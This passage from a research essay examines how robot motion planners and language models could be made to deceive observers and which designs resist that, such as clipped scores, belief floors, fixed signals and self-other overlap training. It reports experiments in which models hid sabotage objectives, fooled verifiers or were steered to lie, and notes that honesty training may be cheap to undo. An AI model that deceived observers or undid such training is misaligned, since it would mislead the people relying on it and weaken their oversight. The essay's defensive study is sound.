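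Without such a change, the village won about 71 percent of its games. A saboteur in any village role lowered its win rate significantly, and the worst case, a saboteur Seer, lowered it by 57 percentage points. A villager who cared only about surviving did not have a fully reversed objective but still lowered the win rate by about 14 points on average, although few of the individual differences were significant.

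The altered players' private reasoning formed distinct groups by objective, while their public statements looked much alike. Twice a day, Fauchard and colleagues asked the other players whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, and more than 90 percent of the answers were "no". One clue was how often players revealed their role or findings. By a rough count of set phrases, loyal Seers did so in 53 percent of their statements, compared with 45 percent for saboteurs and 37 percent for survivors.

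These models were following instructions in a game where players are expected to lie, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do without those instructions. The results are still a partial answer to the objection, because if a few lines of text are enough to change a model's objective, anyone who can change its instructions can override its inclination to be honest.

In a planner, a better observer model improves both cooperative and deceptive paths by construction. Language models that understand other minds better may also become both more cooperative and more deceptive, but the evidence is thin. Huan and colleagues call theory of mind, the ability to reason about others' beliefs, key to effective lying, but they cite research with children and did not test the claim. They did find that lying ability grows with model size and reasoning, though larger models are better at many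 other things too. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. They suspect that the sneaky prover could simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they cannot rule out badly chosen training settings. Fauchard and colleagues suggest using theory of mind to detect hidden objectives. None of these studies measured both cooperation and deception in the same models as their understanding of other minds improved.

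### A reason to keep the observer model

Removing the observer model would remove the easiest route to deception, but a robot could still mislead people by accident. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot able to plan deceptive motion can also measure how misleading its ordinary movements are, and so avoid such accidents. Accidental deception may be common. In Masters and Sardina's route-finding tests, 40 percent of the shortest paths to the true goal were still deceptive halfway to the limit, by a standard that counts ties as deceptive. A robot that considers only efficiency would take those paths with no way to predict what an observer would infer from them.

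However, the check is only as reliable as the observer model. In the scene with the unseen third bottle, the check would approve a reach that misleads the person watching.

For language models, the argument holds only in part. The intervention in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* does what Dragan and colleagues have in mind, since it predicts deception and then corrects for it. But a planner uses one score both to measure deception and to produce it. In Luikham's model, the directions that changed behaviour most came from the last word or symbol of the prompt, where a classifier trained to predict uninstructed lies was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Someone could therefore have an effective way to make this model lie without a reliable way to predict when it would lie uninstructed.

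## Which designs make the reversal harder?

The observer model is worth keeping, so designers need other ways to stop a reversal. A design that prevents accidental reversals may not stop one caused by a user, an attacker or faulty training.

### An objective whose negative is harmless

The ordinary legibility score keeps falling as the observer grows surer of the decoy, so a planner with its sign reversed can keep improving its own score by misleading her further. A designer could flatten that part of the score. None of the papers contains the following construction, which serves only as an illustration. Let p be the observer's belief in the true goal at some moment, and p₀ the belief she would have at that moment if the robot took the straight path (or the cheapest path available, if something is in the way). The planner maximizes

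average of max(0, p − p₀) − λ × (effort beyond that of the straight path)

The robot earns credit for making its goal clearer than a straight reach would, but neither credit nor a penalty for making it less clear.

If an accident reverses the sign of the belief term, the term becomes −max(0, p − p₀), which can never rise above zero. The straight path scores zero on this term and takes less effort than any other path, so it is the best one, and the faulty robot moves like one that ignores observers. This holds for any number of goals and any observer model.

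The three reaches from the worked example show the difference, with λ set to 0.02:

| Score | Bow to the right | Straight | Bow to the left | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legibility, belief term reversed | −0.93 | −0.72 | −0.48 | Left |
| Clipped | 0.11 | 0 | −0.05 | Right |
| Clipped, belief term reversed | −0.21 | 0 | −0.05 | Straight |
| Clipped, whole score reversed | −0.11 | 0 | 0.05 | Left |
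| Clipped, label swapped | −0.05 | 0 | 0.24 | Left |

Clipping does not protect against a label swap, because p and p₀ then refer to the decoy and the planner is rewarded for making the decoy more believable. Writing p₀ − p instead of p − p₀ inside the brackets has the same effect when there are two goals. Clipping also fails if the whole score changes sign, because the planner then favors extra effort, which the left bow adds without penalty. Taking effort out of the score would remove that last weakness. The designer could instead cap effort separately and have the planner choose the path with the least effort when paths tie.

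The drawback of this protection is that the honest planner scores all moments below p₀ equally, however misleading they are, so it may mislead the observer badly for a while to gain clarity later. Clipping the average over the whole reach, instead of each moment, would reduce this problem. The optimizer also needs a starting path with a slight bow. The straight path is exactly at the corner of the max function, where many programs take the slope to be zero, and an optimizer that started there would then never move.

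The idea resembles a principle that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) for avoiding AI outcomes worse than everyone's quick death. A system that maximizes exactly what people value, V, differs by one sign from a system that maximizes −V. Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to leave the worst outcomes out of the system's description of its goals, for example by giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad", so that reversing the sign doesn't single out the worst outcomes. The clipped score similarly gives every belief below p₀ the same value. But the planner still computes p, so one edit would give a deceiver the information it needs, whereas Yudkowsky would prefer a system that didn't contain that information.

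Yudkowsky also discusses a simpler patch, which adds a harmless event W that the system rates as the worst possible outcome. If the sign flips, the system pursues W instead of something terrible. Yudkowsky rejects this for an advanced AI because it would notice that W matters only because its goals include it, and would drop W when designing its successor. A path planner doesn't redesign itself, so a version of the patch could work as an alarm. The designer could add a large penalty for switching on a red lamp. If the whole score then changed sign, the arm would switch on the lamp, though it might still mislead people.

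### A floor under the observer's belief

A designer can also forbid misleading paths by requiring the observer's belief in the true goal to stay above some floor throughout the reach. In the two-bottle scene, a floor of 0.5 rules out the left bow, on which her belief drops to about 0.25. A planner with its sign reversed could still conceal its goal by keeping the hand in the middle of the table for as long as possible, but it could not make the decoy look more likely than the true goal.

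The floor of 0.5 doesn't carry over to other scenes. With three equally likely bottles, the observer's belief in the true goal starts at one third, which is below the floor before the robot moves. The designer could instead require that no other goal ever look more likely than the true one. But that rule fails in the earlier scene with a decoy behind the true bottle, because the simple formula gives the decoy a higher probability when the robot arrives. No path would satisfy the rule, so the robot could never pick up the bottle. The belief p₀ is a more dependable floor because the straight path always meets it. This stricter floor also rules out concealment.

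The floor won't stop an attacker who can change the code, because a single edit can delete it or change "at least" to "at most", which would make it require deception. It is more useful against accidents, since two things now have to go wrong. If each fault appears in one software release in a thousand, and the two are independent, they will coincide in one release in a million. But faults in the same program are often not independent. The bug in OpenAI's training run reversed both the reward and the penalty that was supposed to restrain it. Similarly, if the floor and the score take the true goal from the same label, a label swap will make the floor protect belief in the decoy.

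A safer design gives the job to a separate program that checks each finished path before the motors start. This program should take the true goal from the last point of the path, not from the label. A path that bows left on its way to the right-hand bottle would then fail the check even if a user had swapped the labels. The checker also needs its own camera, or it will miss any bottles the planner misses.

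### Signals with fixed meanings

A robot can announce its goal without predicting what anyone will infer. Suppose it has a lamp on each side, like a car's indicators, and lights the one on the side of the bottle it is about to take. The observer knows the goal before the hand moves. The program doesn't score her beliefs, so it has no belief term whose sign could be reversed.

The lamps can still give false signals. If someone crosses the wires, the robot will signal the wrong side every time, but an observer will soon learn to read the lamps in reverse. A loose wire that fails now and then would do more harm, because she couldn't correct for it. A user who can set the lamps by hand can mislead her at will.

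A design without an observer model can still be reversed. Alice had no model of Bob, but a negative β could still make her hide her goal. Strouse and colleagues count it as an advantage that one parameter covers both cooperation and competition. The lamp rule is harder to reverse because it doesn't measure how much the observer learns, either through a model of her or through mutual information.

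That advantage disappears if a planner chooses the signals. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024), an agent can send messages with agreed meanings as well as move. For example, a self-driving car that has to pass an obstacle while another car approaches can slow down or keep to the right to suggest that it will yield, or it can flash its headlights. In another example, an agent in a maze has five possible goals, A to E. Its first moves make B and D unlikely. It then sends the message "green", which fits A, C and D, followed by "square", which rules out A, so only C remains likely. If it had sent "green" at the start, the observer would still have considered A, C and D, so the planner waits until the agent's moves have made D unlikely.

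To time the messages this well, the planner must predict the observer's beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein's observer assumes that a message is correct with probability α and false with probability ε, and that otherwise the agent stays silent. If ε is small, she will readily believe a false message, and a planner with a different reward could exploit this. It could also send only true messages and choose the ones that rule out the fewest goals. Fixed conventions resist reversal best when the program has no choice about what to signal or when.

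Lamps are also limited in how many objects they can indicate. Two are enough for two bottles but not for a table with 20 objects. People will also keep drawing conclusions from the arm's movement, and a robot with no observer model can't detect when that movement contradicts its lamps.

### One variable for the goal

A program can block label swaps by storing the goal the robot reaches for and the goal its motion conveys in a single variable, so that changing one changes the other. This also prevents the signal from going out of date halfway through a reach. The same variable could control the lamps.

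Binding the goals together prevents a swapped label but doesn't protect the sign of the belief term, which the clipped score does. A planner with both would withstand either error. It would still be vulnerable to an error inside the clip and to an observer model that omits a bottle.

A user could get around the binding by changing the robot's orders. Suppose she tells the arm to take the left-hand bottle, and it begins a legible reach toward it. Halfway there, with the hand 1.5 units to the left, an observer is 95 percent sure that the arm will take the left-hand bottle. The user then changes the order to the right-hand bottle. The robot has signaled its current goal accurately at every moment, yet it has misled the observer more than the left bow in the worked example. The total effort is about 13.2, compared with 7.5 for the left bow.

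The program can't forbid such changes, because a robot has to change its goal when a person takes the bottle it was reaching for. The program could flash both lamps whenever the goal changes, or keep a record of who changed it. Neither would prevent the first deception, but a colleague who saw the lamps flash on every third reach would soon stop relying on that robot's early signals.

### Rooms that give goals away

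Some designers can control the space an agent moves in even if they can't control its software. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change an environment so that any agent in it has to reveal its goal early. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still on a shortest route to another.

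Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights. The gates are at the far end, one to the left and one to the right, and people can walk forward or sideways. Someone can take four steps straight ahead before she has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier in front of the entrance forces her to turn left or right at once, which reduces the measure to 0. The barrier doesn't lengthen the walk to either gate, because she only takes her sideways steps earlier.

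The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's objective. A robot with its sign reversed to make it deceptive would also have to reveal its goal on the first step, as long as it kept to shortest routes. On a table, a low screen running from the hand's starting point to a spot between the bottles would have a similar effect. The hand would have to choose a side immediately, and a false start would mean coming back around the screen. As in costly signaling, the screen would add effort to a deceptive reach but not to an honest one.

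Often no such barrier exists. Keren and colleagues tested four standard planning domains. They allowed 30 minutes per problem and ruled out changes that made any goal take more steps to reach. Their better method found an improvement in 47 percent of the problems in one grid domain, 21 percent in another, 14 percent in logistics and 9 percent in block stacking. The average improvement was about 3.4 steps in the first three domains and 1 step in block stacking.

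The 2014 method assumes that agents take shortest routes, that actions always have the intended result and that the observer sees everything. Deceptive planners violate the first assumption. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), Keren, Gal and Karpas revisit the airport example and let people take up to two more steps than necessary. The worst-case distinctiveness rises to 6. The single barrier no longer lowers it, but three barriers bring it back to 0.

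Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, also study an agent that deliberately uses its spare steps to follow a shortest route to some other goal for as long as it can while staying within its allowance. They prove that allowing more spare steps never lowers the worst-case distinctiveness. Capping a robot's effort therefore helps to protect observers as well as to prevent absurd exaggeration. Raising the cap by a few steps can cancel the benefit of a well-placed barrier.

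Later methods drop other assumptions. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) allows for agents with limited rationality whose actions have uncertain results. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment for a given kind of agent, and use its predictions to choose changes. The agent can be a model of someone who puts too much weight on the near future, or a network trained on records of human behavior. They report that their redesigned environments also made real people's goals easier to recognize.

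The objective of a program that designs rooms can also be reversed. The original method only removes possible moves, which creates no new routes, so the worst-case distinctiveness can't go up. If the program were accidentally set to maximize this measure with as few changes as possible, the best it could do would be to leave the room alone, so the reversal would be harmless. Kasumba and colleagues lose that protection because their program can also unblock squares and move objects, which can make goals harder to recognize.

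Someone who wants to hide goals needs a different measure. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, use one search method to make goals either transparent or private. Their grid matches the airport, with an agent that can take four steps forward before turning. Their program removes one move to make goals transparent. To make them private, it removes four, so every agent has to walk straight ahead for four steps and can't reveal its goal sooner by accident. The owner of a building can therefore choose either effect, but changing walls takes longer than changing a minus sign in a program, and people are more likely to notice.

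### Training a learned agent not to deceive

A language model has no single goal variable to bind and no legibility score to clip, so designers have to change its behaviour through training. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) try to make a model process information about others more like information about itself. They give it pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts. They reason that a model has no motive to mislead itself, so it should mislead Bob less if it handles both cases alike.

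In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues also tried two scenarios that the training prompts did not cover, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all the models had deceived Bob at least 98 percent of the time before training:

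| Model | Deceptive answers to the burglar, before | After | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training carried over well to new scenarios in the two larger models, but in the smallest it hardly carried over to the treasure hunt. The larger models also lost about 0.4 points on a ten-point test of general ability. After training, all three models were less inclined to cause false beliefs, but they could still say where Bob believed an object was when his belief differed from theirs, with an accuracy of 95 percent or more.

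The explanation has weaker support than the result. In Gemma, the overlap measure the researchers used for the other models did not change, and they found an increase only in a different set of layers. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method as driven mainly by intuition and points out that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other.

A second experiment more closely resembles the reaching hand example. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent when the red one was near the false landmark, and the blue agent learned to head there first and turn away later. They then added the overlap training but kept the deceptive reward. The blue agent then moved much like one that had never been rewarded for deception. This is the best evidence here of protection against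 faulty training, although it comes from one small simulation.

In that experiment, "self" meant the blue agent's activations when the red agent was out of sight, and "other" meant its activations when the red agent was in view. The training therefore taught the blue agent to behave as if nobody were watching. That should suppress legible motion as well as deceptive motion, since a robot that exaggerates its motion to help an observer is also responding to her presence. Carauleanu and colleagues did not test this.

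*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) targets deception more directly by scoring whole conversations for it and using reinforcement learning to make models deceive less. One of its measures, belief misalignment, concerns how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. A reward based on this measure depends on the observer's beliefs, much as a legibility score does, and a sign error would train the model to mislead people. The overlap method can also be reversed, since flipping its sign would push the representations of self and other apart.

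Neither method is designed to withstand an attacker. Carauleanu and colleagues say they still have to test theirs in adversarial settings, such as when a model conceals its intentions for a long time. Fine-tuning all three language models five times took them about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. Someone with the weights might be able to reverse the training with just as little computation.

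Developers try to make a model tamper-resistant, so that further training can't easily restore a behaviour they have removed. They typically do this by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for resisting them. But they can simulate only the attacks they think of, and retraining with a different data set or learning rate may still restore the behaviour. Resistance to retraining also doesn't rule out interference that leaves the weights unchanged. The interventions that made Llama models lie, for example, added a direction to the activations.

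For a planner written in ordinary code, the nearest equivalent is a digital signature. The robot's controller refuses to run software that the manufacturer hasn't signed, which stops many outsiders from installing altered code. The signature doesn't protect against the manufacturer's own mistakes, because a manufacturer that hasn't noticed a flipped plus or minus in the program will approve it anyway.

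### When hiding a goal is legitimate

Removing the ability to deceive would remove some useful abilities. A convoy carrying someone whose life is in danger shouldn't reveal its destination, and a robot that plays soccer needs to feint. Pozanco and colleagues argue that people under continuous monitoring may want to keep their plans private, and an assistant that moved around on their behalf would have to hide those plans too. In the burglar test, the larger models nearly always told Bob where to find the valuable object after overlap training, which few owners of a household robot would want.

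Many of these uses need only concealment. A floor that keeps every other goal from looking more likely than the true one would let the convoy leave an observer undecided without misleading her. It would not let the soccer robot feint, but players expect tricks from an opponent and have agreed to the game. So a manufacturer could sell that robot with a deceptive planner and leave the planner out of a warehouse arm, because the people who work beside the arm haven't agreed to be deceived.

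In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) also want to keep the ability to model people. They use it for explanations, but it can also serve obfuscation and lies. They doubt whether people want AI agents to tell even white lies, and they argue that agents should understand people's mental models but not exploit them with intent to cause harm. Intent is a poor test for the failures discussed here, though, because a robot that misleads people through a missing minus sign has no intent to harm them. The three researchers also warn that people can be harmed when they mistake an agent that is modelling them for a simple tool. A visible notice stating that a robot plans its movements around observers, and whether it may conceal its goals, would at least tell people not to take its movements at face value.

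The table rates each design against the four threats, where an attacker is someone who can change the software:

| Design | Accident | User | Attacker | Faulty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped score | Stops a reversed belief term, but not a swapped label | Stops a reversed sign setting, but not a label swap | No protection | A reversed belief term would teach efficient motion |
| Belief floor in a separate checker | Good, unless both programs share the fault | Good, if users can't switch it off | No protection if the attacker can change both programs | Can reject misleading paths before the robot moves |
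| Fixed signals | A constant error is easy to notice, an occasional one is not | Good, if users can't set the signals | No protection | Nothing to train |
| One goal variable | Stops outdated labels, but not sign errors | Stops label swaps, but not changes of orders | No protection | No protection |
| Rearranged environment | Good while effort is limited | Good while effort is limited | Good until the attacker lifts the effort limit | Good while effort is limited |
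| Self-other overlap training | Untested | Much less deception in most scenarios, none of them adversarial | Untested, and perhaps cheap to undo | Worked in one small simulation |
| Signed code or tamper-resistant weights | No protection | No protection against permitted settings | Signatures stop many outsiders; weights may resist only the attacks that developers simulated | No protection |
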